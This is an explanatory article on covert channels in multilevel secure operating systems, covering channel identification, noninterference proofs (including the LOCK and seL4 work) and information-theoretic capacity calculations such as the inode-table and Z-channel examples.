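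The same operation can also be useful for signaling in one system state and useless in another. In UNIX, if a file with the given name already exists, "creat" empties it, which frees disk space. Otherwise it makes a new file, which uses up a free inode (the record that describes a file). High has to set up the right state for each bit, and the time this takes reduces the channel's rate.

Analysts have to separate the real channels from the potential ones by hand. As He and Gligor noted, no program can do this in every case, because the problem is equivalent to the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which is unsolvable in general. Usually few flows are left to check by this stage because, as Gligor noted, flows through the TCB's interface typically outnumber potential channels by several orders of magnitude.

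But this step depends most on the analyst's skill. Kemmerer wrote that finding a working sequence "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed". An analyst can confirm that a channel is real by demonstrating it, but to dismiss one safely, the analyst needs a reason why no sequence could work, such as the mode setting in the read operation. Failing to think of a sequence isn't sufficient, since an attacker might think of one.

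### Timing channels and hardware

These methods work much better for storage channels than for timing channels. Kemmerer did show how to find a timing channel with the matrix, by adding an operation that lets a process give up the processor early. High can then change which process is running. This is useless as a storage channel because Low can only learn that Low itself is running. But if Low has a clock, High and Low can use these changes as a processor-scheduling channel. The analyst has to think of this use of the clock, since the R and M entries don't reveal it. Gligor's guide describes the matrix as no more effective for timing channels than examining each system call ad hoc.

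He and Gligor proposed a more systematic search of the source code. Their method looks for a shared variable that one operation alters and that appears in the condition of an "if" statement or a loop in another operation. The second operation's running time then usually depends on the variable's value. Since no program can always determine whether two branches take the same time, He and Gligor assumed that the times always differ. This produces some false alarms, which the analyst has to remove later.

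They also looked for operations whose running time depends on a value the caller supplies. High can use such an operation to vary how long it holds the processor, and any process waiting for the processor can receive the signal. Low doesn't need access to any variable that High alters, so the search only has to list the possible senders.

This analysis showed that closing a storage channel can leave a timing channel. If High signals by using up a resource, the developer can suppress the error message Low would receive when the resource runs out. But the operation still takes a different path when the resource is unavailable, and Low may be able to detect that from the response time.

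Some timing channels don't appear in the source code. High can signal by loading a variable into main memory or leaving it on disk, much as Mullen's Multics program did with the pages of a library file. The statement that reads the variable is the same either way, and whether the channel exists depends on the machine's storage and how the system manages it. He and Gligor concluded that source-code analysis alone can't find all timing channels. They considered hardware channels harder to use reliably, but acknowledged that they usually have higher bandwidth than software channels. A search limited to software can therefore miss some of the fastest channels in the system.

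### Specifications that don't match the code

Analysts who search only a specification can also miss channels that exist only in the finished program. In Kemmerer's example, the specification lets the in-use set grow without limit. A real system has limited memory, so a programmer must decide how large to make the set, and it might have room for fewer processes than have permission to read the file. High could then fill the set and cause an error that Low can detect.

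Developers could rule out such additions if they could prove that the code contains only the flows in its specification. Gligor wrote in 1993 that no formal method for doing this existed. The only significant attempt on a finished system, for SCOMP, was thorough but informal. It showed that a significant amount of the code, including code for auditing, debugging and monitoring performance, had no counterpart in the formal specification. The developers had considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but its variables could still provide storage channels. This gap weakens the assurance behind an A1 rating, since the Orange Book required formal methods at that class and most of the tools for them worked on specifications.

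### Browne's test for completeness

Even a careful search may not find every channel. Kemmerer stated that the matrix could make an analyst more confident of having found them all but could not guarantee it. In *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* (1994), Browne defined completeness for a list of channels and gave a mathematical test for it.

Under Browne's definition, a complete list doesn't have to include every channel. It has to include enough of them to account for all the secret information that Low could learn from the system's output. The definition uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let *V* stand for all the information that the system protects. A set of channels *C* is complete if observing those channels reduces Low's uncertainty about *V* by as much, on average, as observing the system's entire output:

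Δ*H*(*V* | *C*) = Δ*H*(*V* | output)

An equivalent test is to try to predict the output. Suppose an observer knows everything Low is authorized to know, the earlier output, and the signals on all the channels in the list. If the list is complete, anything the observer still can't predict must be random noise unrelated to the secrets. Browne proved that a list is complete if and only if the output can be written as a fixed function of these known quantities and such noise.

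Browne illustrated the idea with a system that has two secret inputs and three unclassified outputs, all single bits. Any one output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the inputs are, and any two outputs together also reveal nothing about the inputs. But all three together reveal something. According to Browne's probability tables, the chance that the outputs contain an odd number of 1s is about 79 per cent when both inputs are 0, and about 28 per cent when only the second input is 1. Low can tell these cases apart by observing the outputs for long enough while High holds the inputs steady.

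Suppose two analysts study this system, and neither examines all three outputs together. The first lists many channels, some involving more than one output, but none involving the second output. The second analyst lists far fewer, simpler channels, which together cover all three outputs. Only the second analyst's list is complete, but every channel on both lists has zero capacity when considered alone.

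This is a serious problem for the Orange Book's guideline, which applies its limits to one channel at a time. The second analyst could find a complete set of channels, correctly determine that each has a rate of zero, and still have a system that leaks. Browne therefore separated finding enough channels, which is the only problem the test addresses, from calculating how much they can carry together.

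The test is also hard to apply. Browne suggested an analyst could start with an empty list and keep adding channels until the output fits the required form. But there may be no easy way to tell whether it fits, or to find the missing channel if it doesn't, and the process might never end. Browne thought these problems made the test impractical for an arbitrary system.

Browne instead recommended designing systems so that their channels are easy to identify. In one such design, called Mode Security, the system runs in one of several fixed modes and occasionally switches between them. Within a mode, its output depends only on information that Low may know and on noise. All the covert channels therefore involve the decision to change modes, so the analyst knows in advance where to look.

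## Proving that no information flows

If an empty list of channels passes Browne's test for completeness, Low can learn nothing about the secrets, and the developer has no channels to measure, slow down or audit. Proving this requires an exact definition of "learning nothing", which the military access rules don't include.

### Why the access rules are not enough

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the standard model of those rules at MITRE in the 1970s. It describes subjects (processes) that read and write objects such as files, each with a security level. A proof that a system satisfies the Bell-LaPadula model therefore covers only what the analyst has described as a read or write of an object.

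This explains how the kernel that Millen verified at MITRE could satisfy the model and still leak information through the disk quota. A quota isn't normally treated as an object with a level, and learning that the disk is full isn't treated as a read. Millen pointed out in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) that even the error message denying access to an object is a source of information.

In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) objected that such models define security by the mechanism that enforces it, so they give no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate. It is also easy to construct systems that obey the letter of the rules but are obviously insecure. Defenders of the models replied that an implementation must be a "faithful representation" of the model, but never formally defined that term.

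### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined security by what users can observe. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For example, suppose High's commands to create, change and delete a file do not interfere with Low. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system will always report to Low that the file doesn't exist, whatever High has done since.

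The formal definition treats the TCB as an abstract machine. Requests from processes are its inputs, its replies are its outputs, and the contents of its internal variables are its state. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from process Y, and let Y(*w*) be the reply Y receives to that last input. Let *w*/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

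Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X)

For a multilevel system, X is High and Y is Low. A tiny disk illustrates the definition. Both processes can take a block of storage, and Low can also check whether a block is available to it. One version of the machine has a single block that High and Low share, and the other has two blocks, one reserved for each process.

| Input sequence | Reply to Low with a shared block | Reply to Low with reserved blocks |
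|---|---|---|
| High takes a block, Low asks | "Full" | "Free" |
| High's input deleted: Low asks | "Free" | "Free" |

This one pair of sequences is enough to show that the shared version fails. The reserved version passes because the reply depends only on whether Low has taken its own block, and deleting High's inputs can't change that. However, Low can't use High's block even when High doesn't need it.

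The definition covers whole sequences because a machine can leak information after a delay. As Gligor explained, a machine might hold back each of High's inputs and reveal it to Low several requests later. A test that checked only Low's next reply would miss this channel.

### The unwinding theorem

Nobody can check every possible input sequence one by one. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer published the *unwinding theorem*, which reduces the problem to conditions on single steps. The analyst first decides which states of the machine look the same to Low. In Rushby's version, the machine is then secure if it meets three conditions:

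1. **Output consistency.** If two states look the same to Low, any request from Low gets the same reply in both.
2. **Step consistency.** If two states look the same to Low, they still look the same after the same action takes place in both.
3. **Local respect for the policy.** An action by High leaves the machine in a state that looks the same to Low as the state before it.

Comparing two copies of the machine shows why these conditions are sufficient. Both start in the same state, but the first runs the full sequence and the second runs it without High's inputs. When Low acts, both copies take the step, and step consistency keeps them looking alike to Low. When High acts, only the first copy takes the step, but the third condition keeps Low from seeing the difference. At the end, output consistency guarantees that Low gets the same reply from both.

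On the disk with reserved blocks, two states look the same to Low if Low's own block is the same in both. All three conditions hold. On the shared disk, output consistency requires the analyst to count the shared block as part of what Low sees. High can change that block, so the third condition fails. The failure also shows which action and variable make up the channel.

In a real system, the analyst can assign a level to each variable in the specification and count two states as the same for Low if they agree on every variable at or below Low's level. This choice can be difficult, and Millen warned that an analyst who doesn't find the best one will get false alarms, as in syntactic flow analysis. For instance, if the comparison includes a variable that High changes but that never affects Low's replies, the third condition fails even though nothing leaks.

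Gligor listed further practical drawbacks in 1993. The method needs a formal specification or possibly source code, applying it by hand to a large TCB may be impractical, and no automated tools could handle such systems. Gligor thought it best suited to proving that trusted processes are isolated from one another, and less suited to kernels, which contain many shared variables.

Some systems also have to let information out deliberately. Rushby's example is a controller that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The text of each message must pass through the encryption device, while its address goes around the device unencrypted so the network can deliver it. The plaintext affects what comes out, so the system fails the original definition even when it works as intended. The policy is *intransitive*, meaning information may flow from the plaintext side to the device and from the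 device to the network, but not directly from the plaintext side to the network.

Goguen and Meseguer later recognized that their first method for such policies was incorrect. Haigh and Young found a satisfactory definition, in which a plaintext action may affect the network only if a permitted intermediary acts after it. Rushby adopted this definition but argued that the unwinding theorem Haigh and Young had derived from it was wrong. He then used a computer to check the proof of a replacement theorem.

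### Nondeterminism and probability

The equation Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X) assumes that the same inputs always produce the same reply. Many systems are nondeterministic, meaning that their replies can also depend on things outside the model, such as a device's exact timing. David Sutherland's 1986 definition, *nondeducibility*, allows for such systems. A system is secure under this definition if Low's observations never rule out any of High's possible inputs.

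Millen compared noninterference and nondeducibility using a machine with two states, 0 and 1. It has three users, High, Low and a third person, and any input flips the state, which Low can see. The machine fails the noninterference test because a single input from High changes what Low sees from 0 to 1. It is secure under nondeducibility if Low can't see the third user's inputs, because that user may have caused the flip, so a state of 1 rules out nothing about High. If Low can see those inputs, Low can work out whether High made an odd or even number of inputs, and the machine is insecure under nondeducibility too.

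Nondeducibility also ignores how likely each explanation is. Suppose that the third user makes an odd number of inputs only one time in ten, and that High is equally likely to send an odd or an even number. If Low sees a 1 after making no inputs of its own, there is a 90 per cent chance that High's number was odd. Low has learned a great deal, even though it can't rule out an even number. Browne's system with three outputs similarly passes because the secret inputs change how likely each combination of outputs is but don't rule any out.

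McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* raised a different objection, that nondeducibility describes information sharing rather than information flow. Suppose a High program keeps a copy of every Low file. Low can then deduce some of what High holds, but no information has flowed from High to Low. McLean's own model uses probabilities and takes account of the order of events. Given everything Low has done and seen so far, adding High's history must not change the probability of what Low sees next. James Gray developed a related probabilistic definition in 1991 and proved that a system satisfying it transmits no information in the sense used in information theory.

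Millen had already proved a similar result for the original definition. If High does not interfere with Low, and High's inputs are statistically independent of everyone else's, the capacity of the channel between them is zero. Without this independence, Low might learn about High from a third user whose behaviour happens to match High's, even if the machine leaks nothing.

A machine can fail the noninterference test and still have zero capacity. This happens in the two-state machine if the third user is equally likely to make an odd or an even number of inputs and Low can't observe them, because Low can then learn nothing about High from the state. Millen therefore called noninterference pessimistic, because it implicitly assumes that an attacker may know or control all the other users' inputs. That assumption seems reasonable for a system that might contain several Trojan horses, but it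 means that a failed proof doesn't establish that information can leak in practice.

### Joining and refining secure parts

Developers build large systems from smaller parts, so they would like to prove each part secure and conclude that the whole is secure. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that this reasoning can fail, using two machines that are each secure under nondeducibility but insecure when combined.

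The first machine receives secret inputs and produces secret outputs at random moments, and it counts both. At some point it publicly reports that it has stopped counting, then outputs whether the total was odd or even. Low learns nothing about the inputs from this, since the unknown number of random outputs could have made the total either odd or even. The second machine works the same way, except that it stops counting when it receives a public signal.

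Now suppose someone connects the two machines so that each machine's secret outputs become secret inputs to the other, and the first machine's announcement signals the second to stop. Every secret message between them adds one to both totals. If no other secret inputs arrive, the two reports must agree. But if High sends one extra input to either machine, the reports differ. High can therefore send Low a bit by sending one extra input or none. The random outputs that protected each machine on its own no longer help, because they affect both totals equally.

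McCullough solved this with a stricter property called *restrictiveness*. Roughly, after a secret input arrives, the system must be able to hide its effect from Low using only later secret events, whatever public input comes next. The second machine fails this test because the signal to stop may arrive immediately after a secret input, leaving no time for another secret output. McCullough proved that connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system.

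*Refinement*, which turns a general specification into a detailed program, causes a similar problem. Suppose a specification allows the system to give Low either of two free blocks. A programmer could write code that chooses the first block when a secret bit is 0 and the second when it is 1. The code satisfies the specification but leaks the bit.

Ordinary safety properties don't have this problem because they only rule out bad behaviour, and a program that does fewer things than its specification allows can't introduce any. As *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains, security properties can't be expressed just by ruling out certain behaviours, and step-by-step development tends not to preserve them. One solution is to prohibit any unspecified choice that users could observe. Researchers are still looking for others, as in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent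 Systems* (2025).

### The Secure Ada Target and LOCK

Honeywell's Secure Ada Target was an early test of noninterference on a real design. Haigh and colleagues wrote the requirement in Gypsy, a specification language with its own theorem prover, and tried to prove that the high-level design met it. According to Gligor, the design did not quite attain the goal. The attempt was still useful, since analysts can find a channel by examining a condition they cannot prove.

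The same Honeywell team began work in 1987 on a successor, LOCK (the Logical Coprocessing Kernel), meant to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, reported that the developers used noninterference extensively to prove the "limited extent" of LOCK's storage channels. So they were using the method to show where the remaining channels were, rather than to prove that none existed.

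These proofs covered the designed behaviour of the TCB's interface, not the 115,887 lines of code in the TCB. The developers had tried to specify the lower levels in Gypsy, but the result was too complex for the software of the late 1980s. They matched the specification to the code only for the data structures and two of the TCB's services. Even at the design level, 61 per cent of the Gypsy text was lemmas, or intermediate results, that the theorem prover needed. Proofs ran so long that one mathematician used three computers at once, and there were doubts about whether the prover was sound. The team had more success with proofs written for other mathematicians to read.

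The formal work added about 58 per cent to the cost of developing LOCK's TCB software and uncovered 68 per cent of the flaws that the team found in the system's multilevel security. More testing would probably have lowered this share, because LOCK's developers never systematically tested access between all the levels in a chosen set. The developers of LOCK's successor found many flaws when they first ran such tests.

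That successor, the Standard Mail Guard, passed email between classified and unclassified networks, which required its application software to bypass the multilevel rules. The formal analysis showed only that the system enforced those rules except when privileged software bypassed them. Smith said this made the analysis irrelevant to the guard's main job. Later releases extended the policy to specify how the guard itself should behave. LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation, partly because of the cost. Customers relied on its documentation and, for the mail guard, on independent testing.

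### The seL4 proof

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved an information-flow property for the actual C code of the seL4 kernel, which is 8,830 lines long. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel that provides only basic services such as memory protection and messages between programs. It can divide a computer into partitions that communicate only through channels set up in advance.

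The property is a variant of intransitive noninterference. If two possible states of the system look the same to a partition, to the scheduler and to every partition allowed to send it information, then the states that result after any number of further steps must also look the same to that partition. This hides the contents of other partitions but not the fact that they have run, which isn't secret because the partitions take turns on a fixed schedule.

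Murray and colleagues used an unwinding condition to prove the information-flow property for an abstract specification simpler than the C code. They could then extend the result to the code without reasoning about it directly, because other researchers had already spent about 25 person-years proving that the code behaves as the specification describes. The property, as Murray and colleagues defined it, still holds after refinement because it prohibits any nondeterminism that users can observe.

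The existing specification was nondeterministic in several places, where the code made visible choices using data that the specification left out. Each of these was a potential storage channel. Making the specification more exact took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The final proof was 27,756 lines long, and a theorem prover checked every step.

The work also exposed covert channels in the kernel's ordinary services. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it (a token that grants access) disappears. When one partition deletes its capability, the result could therefore depend on whether another partition still has one. The team closed this channel by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions where no partition can reach the copy. As a result, nobody can remove a communication channel between partitions once the system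 is running.

Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, provided another channel. The proof assumes that the system has disabled all of them except the timer's, so programs must repeatedly check whether a device is ready. It also assumes that devices can't access memory directly, that the initial configuration is correct, and that the hardware, the compiler, the startup code and 450 lines of assembly code work as intended. A channel could still exist in hardware the model leaves out, such as extra processor registers that the kernel fails to clear.

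The largest exclusion is timing. The model represents time only as a series of timer ticks, so the proof provides little assurance about timing channels, and the team knew that seL4 had some. For example, a partition could delay the next one by making a system call just before its own turn ended. Partitions could also affect one another's speed through shared caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. *Time Protection* (2018) described the isolation of stored data as a solved problem but said that timing was still unsolved.

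### Proofs in 2025 and 2026

Information-flow proofs now cover more hardware and rest on fewer assumptions. The seL4 project reports that its developers have completed the confidentiality proof for RISC-V processors and that the verification company Proofcraft has done the same for 64-bit Arm processors. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that users no longer have to trust the compiler at moderate optimization levels, because a tool checks its output automatically. But the group says that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute", since they apply only to the channels in the hardware model. In practice, they cover storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

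seL4 is no longer an isolated case. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, includes machine-checked results for a simple kernel on 32-bit Arm processors and for a model of KVM, a widely used program for running several virtual machines on one computer. The KVM proof allows for the way modern processors reorder memory operations.

Other researchers are verifying the tools that check programs for leaks. In *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security*, Zhang (2026) used the proof assistant Dafny to prove that every program accepted by a set of checking rules satisfies *nontransitive* noninterference. This property differs from intransitive noninterference, and its policies restrict the flow of information between the components of a program. Researchers had already proposed several such sets of rules, but according to Zhang, none had a machine-checked proof.

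### A yes-or-no answer

A system fails the noninterference test whether its channel carries one bit a year or a million bits per second. The test is therefore most useful where the developer can practically remove every interaction, as on the disk with reserved blocks. In 1992 Proctor and Neumann called multilevel systems without covert channels "grossly impractical" with the technology of the time, although they thought that designers should stop taking the channels for granted. Other ways of sharing resources could avoid many of these channels with some loss of efficiency, but not in a practical general-purpose processor that served several levels.

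Two decades later, Murray and colleagues similarly argued that nobody could fully guarantee the absence of timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best option was to reduce their bandwidth according to the risks of each installation. A developer who proves that the storage channels are closed may therefore still have to decide how many bits per second to tolerate through timing channels.

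## Calculating a channel's capacity

A developer deciding whether to tolerate a channel needs to know the highest rate at which it can carry information. The Orange Book told developers to determine this rate but gave no formula. Researchers found one in information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. In 1987 Millen showed how to treat a computer as a communication line, where High's actions are the input, Low's observations are the output, and everyone else's activity can act as noise.

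### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. An event with probability *P* carries −log₂ *P* bits of "surprise". The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity *X* is its average surprise:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*)

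Millen's two-state machine, described earlier, is a one-bit example. Low sees only whether High and a third user together made an odd or an even number of inputs. Let *X* stand for whether High's number of inputs is odd, and *Y* for what Low sees. If High is equally likely to choose odd or even, *H*(*X*) is 1 bit.

If the third user's number is odd one time in ten, Low's best guess about High is right 90 per cent of the time. The uncertainty that remains is the *conditional entropy*:

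*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

The *mutual information* is the difference between Low's uncertainty before and after the observation:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*) ≈ 0.531 bits

Low therefore learns only a little over half a bit from each observation, even though its guess is right nine times in ten. The rest of the channel's use goes to correcting the wrong guesses.

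High can't control the noise but can choose how often to send each symbol. *Capacity* is the largest mutual information that High can achieve this way. In Millen's machine, High does best by sending odd and even equally often, which gives a capacity of 0.531 bits per observation. The capacity would be one bit if Low always knew the third user's contribution. A capacity figure therefore depends on both the machine and an assumption about what other users do.

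### From bits per symbol to bits per second

The Orange Book's guideline uses bits per second, so the developer also needs to know how long each symbol takes. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels — Here to Stay?*, gave the formula for a channel in which each transmission is independent of earlier ones. If *T* is the time a symbol takes and *E*(*T*) is its average, then

*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *E*(*T*)

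High has to maximize the whole ratio, since the mix of symbols that carries the most information may also take longer to send.

A simple processor-scheduling channel shows the difference. Low submits a series of short jobs. High sends a 0 by submitting nothing, and Low's job then takes one unit of time, or tick. High sends a 1 by submitting a job as well, and Low's job then takes two ticks. If High sends both symbols equally often, each carries 1 bit and takes 1.5 ticks on average, for a rate of 0.667 bits per tick. If High instead sends a 0 about 62 per cent of the time, each symbol carries only 0.959 bits on average but takes 1.38 ticks, so the rate rises to its maximum of 0.694 bits per tick. To reach that rate, High needs a code that turns ordinary data into a stream with more 0s than 1s.

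### Counting messages

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the capacity of a noiseless channel by counting messages. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different messages that take exactly time *t* to send. Receiving one of them conveys log₂ *N*(*t*) bits, so the capacity is

*C* = lim log₂ *N*(*t*) / *t*

as *t* grows without limit. For a teletype with 32 symbols of equal length, this gives 5 bits per symbol.

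In the scheduling channel, every message ends with either a one-tick or a two-tick symbol. The number of messages of length *t* is therefore the number of length *t* − 1 plus the number of length *t* − 2:

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2)

This produces the Fibonacci sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. For long messages, each extra tick multiplies the count by nearly the same factor *x*. Substituting *x*^*t* for *N*(*t*) gives 1 = *x*^−1 + *x*^−2, whose positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Its base-2 logarithm is 0.694, the same capacity as before.

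Counting also works when the channel restricts the order of the symbols. In Shannon's telegraph example, a space can't follow another space, so the available symbols depend on whether the last one was a space. Shannon represented this with two *states* and wrote a counting equation for each.

In 1989 Millen applied this method to covert channels, where the time needed to send a bit often depends on the bit before it. For instance, High doesn't need to spend time filling a table that is already full. Gligor wrote that two states are enough for most covert channels of practical interest, because the state usually depends only on the last signal.

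### The inode-table channel

Gligor's guide applies Millen's method to a channel in Secure Xenix. The system has a shared table of inodes, the records that describe files, and a process can't open another file when the table is full. High signals by filling the last entry or leaving it free. Low then tries to open a file, reading failure as a 1 and success as a 0.

The times come from an IBM PS/2 model 80. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and switching between processes took 3. Each bit requires two switches, one from High to Low and one back.

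| Table before the bit | Bit | What High and Low do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | High does nothing; Low fails to open a file | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | High closes a file; Low opens one, then closes it | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | High does nothing; Low opens a file, then closes it | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | High opens a file; Low fails to open one | 30 ms |

Let *F*(*t*) be the number of messages lasting *t* milliseconds that can start with the table full, and *G*(*t*) the number that can start with it not full. Each message begins with one of the two bits available in its starting state, and the rest of the message starts from the state that bit leaves behind:

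*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 18) + *G*(*t* − 18.4)

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t* − 18.2) + *F*(*t* − 30)

For long messages, both counts grow by the same factor *x* per millisecond. Substituting *F*(*t*) = *A x*^*t* and *G*(*t*) = *B x*^*t* gives

*A*(1 − *x*^−18) = *B x*^−18.4

*B*(1 − *x*^−18.2) = *A x*^−30

Multiplying the two equations together eliminates *A* and *B*:

(1 − *x*^−18)(1 − *x*^−18.2) = *x*^−48.4

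The equation's largest solution, found numerically, is *x* ≈ 1.0336, where both sides are about 0.202. Its base-2 logarithm is 0.04763 bits per millisecond, so the capacity is 47.63 bits per second. That is about six characters a second, and nearly fifty times the guideline's acceptable rate for most environments.

### The informal formula

Developers could get a similar answer without solving an equation. Tsai and Gligor (1988), in *A bandwidth computation model for covert storage channels and its applications*, proposed dividing one bit by the average time it takes to send:

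*B* = *b* / (*T*r + *T*s + 2*T*cs)

*T*s is the average time High takes to set the variable. *T*r is the average time Low takes to read it and prepare for the next bit, and *T*cs is the time one process switch takes. The factor *b* allows for different encodings and is usually 1.

For the inode table, *T*s is 3.05 milliseconds, *T*r is 12.1 and the two switches take 6. The total is 21.15 milliseconds, the average of the four times in the table, which gives an estimated rate of 47.28 bits per second.

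Millen's method gives a slightly higher figure because it lets High use the faster transitions more often. At full capacity, High uses the 30-millisecond transition for about 22 per cent of bits instead of 25 per cent. This reduces the average time per bit to 20.8 milliseconds, while the information in each bit falls by less than 1 per cent.

Gligor reported that the two methods differed by at most 20 per cent on Secure Xenix when a 0 and a 1 took similar times. The gap can be much larger if the developer slows only one of the two symbols. For example, if the developer adds a one-second delay whenever an attempt to open a file fails, the average of the four times rises to 521 milliseconds, so the informal formula gives 1.9 bits per second. But High can send a 1 only about once in twenty symbols and encode most of the data in the number of quick 0s between 1s. Millen's equation accounts for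 this encoding and gives 4.2 bits per second.

The informal formula is therefore least reliable when a developer is checking whether a delay has worked. Gligor preferred Millen's method for this reason and because it requires the analyst to describe a realistic sequence of steps. The guide treated the A1 requirement for formal methods as a reason to use Millen's method or another based on information theory.

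### The Z-channel

Both calculations assume that every symbol arrives correctly. In many covert channels, other users can corrupt one symbol but not the other. Moskowitz and Kang's example is a database that keeps copies of low-level data at higher levels. When Low wants to update an item, every user with a copy must agree, and a single refusal cancels the update. High sends a 1 by refusing, which always works. High sends a 0 by agreeing, but Low still receives a 1 if anyone else refuses. With thirteen other users who each refuse one update in twenty, only about half the 0s get through.

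Engineers call this a *Z-channel*, after the shape of its diagram. Let *p* be the probability that a 0 arrives correctly, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. If both symbols take the same time, the capacity in bits per symbol is

*C* = log₂(1 + *p q*^(*q*/*p*))

If half the 0s arrive as 1s, *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and the capacity is log₂ 1.25, or 0.322 bits per symbol. High reaches this rate by sending 0s about 40 per cent of the time. The noise removes two-thirds of the capacity, although it changes only half of the 0s. A system could also add such noise on purpose, though this would somewhat hinder its legitimate users.

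### Noisy timing channels

In a timing channel, noise also changes how long symbols take to send. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) returned to the scheduling channel and added an innocent high-level user who sometimes submits jobs. If this user submits a job while High is sending a 0, Low waits two ticks and reads a 1.

Suppose a 0 takes time *t*₁ when it arrives correctly, and a 1 or a corrupted 0 takes *t*₂. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the positive solution of

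1 = *x*^−*t*₂ + *p q*^(*q*/*p*) *x*^−*t*₁

Without noise, this becomes Shannon's equation. If noise corrupts half the 0s in the scheduling channel, the capacity falls from 0.694 to 0.180 bits per tick. The same equation applies to a ring network of three computers at different security levels. The token that gives permission to transmit takes twice as long to return to the lowest-level computer if the middle one has sent a message.

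Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, considered a busier system, in which competition for the processor adds a random delay to every reply. Low sends a query whose answer takes at least one tick if High does nothing and at least two if High interferes. Low waits at most two ticks, reading a reply before then as 0 and no reply as 1. This is another Z-channel, because High's 1s always arrive correctly but a 0 becomes a 1 if other users delay the reply too long.

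Low's strategy also affects the rate. Moskowitz and Miller compared sending a query every two ticks with sending the next one as soon as a reply arrives. Without noise, the channel can carry 0.5 bits per tick under the first strategy and 0.694 under the second. If half the 0s arrive late, their formulas give about 0.161 and 0.171. The second strategy loses most of its advantage because most of Low's queries take the full two ticks.

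### Why an estimate can be too high or too low

Gligor wanted developers to calculate a maximum, so the guide told them to make assumptions that favour the attacker. They assume that no other processes are running. Other processes can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent, according to Tsai and Gligor, but a developer can't rely on them to be active when High and Low are. Developers also assume that synchronization takes no time, because High and Low choose their method privately and an analyst can't predict it.

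The third assumption is that High and Low use the fastest suitable operations. The developer must time these operations as the channel would use them. In UNIX, for example, the "chsize" operation is faster when it expands a file than when it shrinks one. But only shrinking a file frees disk space, so using the expansion time would overstate the speed of a channel that depends on free space. For the process switch, Gligor recommended measuring it many times, perhaps a hundred thousand, and using the lowest value.

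These assumptions make the result an upper bound only for the channel, machine and symbols in the calculation. An attacker may exceed it by combining channels, which Gligor called *aggregation*. High can set several variables before Low runs, sending many bits for one pair of process switches. Several pairs of processes can also use different channels at the same time. To estimate the effect, Gligor suggested setting the switching time to zero and, for channels used in parallel, adding their rates. For the inode table alone, removing the switching time raises the informal estimate from 47 to 66 bits per second. Even this method can underestimate the leak. In Browne's example, described earlier, channels that each have zero capacity reveal information when Low observes them together.

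Estimates also become outdated when the hardware changes. Processor, disk and memory speeds affect the result, as do caches. Gligor considered memory size the least obvious factor. A machine with little memory spends more time moving data to and from disk during the test, which makes its operations seem slower. A developer who measures a channel on such a machine may therefore underestimate its rate on a customer's machine with more memory.

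An attacker may also use symbols that the analyst didn't consider. If High can delay Low's job by zero, one or two ticks, the scheduling channel has three symbols and its capacity rises from 0.694 to 0.879 bits per tick. As the maximum delay increases, the capacity approaches 1 bit per tick. Moskowitz and colleagues noted that extra symbols can greatly increase the capacity of a noiseless timing channel, but found the noisy case too difficult to solve in general.

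Capacity describes long messages sent over a channel that continues to exist. A channel that leaks a fixed amount of data and then disappears has zero capacity, however large that amount is.

### Capacity and bandwidth

The Orange Book and Gligor's guide call a channel's maximum rate its "bandwidth". Moskowitz and Kang objected because communication engineers already used this word for something else, the range of frequencies a signal occupies. For a signal of bandwidth *W* and power *P*, with random noise of power *N*, Shannon had shown that

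*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*)

Capacity depends on more than bandwidth. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz can carry 3,000 bits per second if the signal and noise are equally strong, but nearly 30,000 if the signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise. Moskowitz and Kang cited the Orange Book and a 1992 paper by Moskowitz and Miller as examples of the incorrect use of "bandwidth".

### Measuring channels on current processors

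Researchers usually study timing channels in modern processors by measuring them directly, for example by estimating mutual information from samples. *Time Protection* had a sender choose secret values while a receiver timed its own operations. The paper then calculated how much those times revealed about the values.

Random variation makes this estimate positive even when there is no channel. To allow for this, the researchers made 100 shuffled datasets by randomly reassigning the recorded times to the secret values, which destroys any real connection between them, and recalculated the mutual information for each. An original estimate above the range expected from the shuffled data is evidence of a leak. A lower estimate doesn't prove that the system is secure, since the test may have missed a leak.

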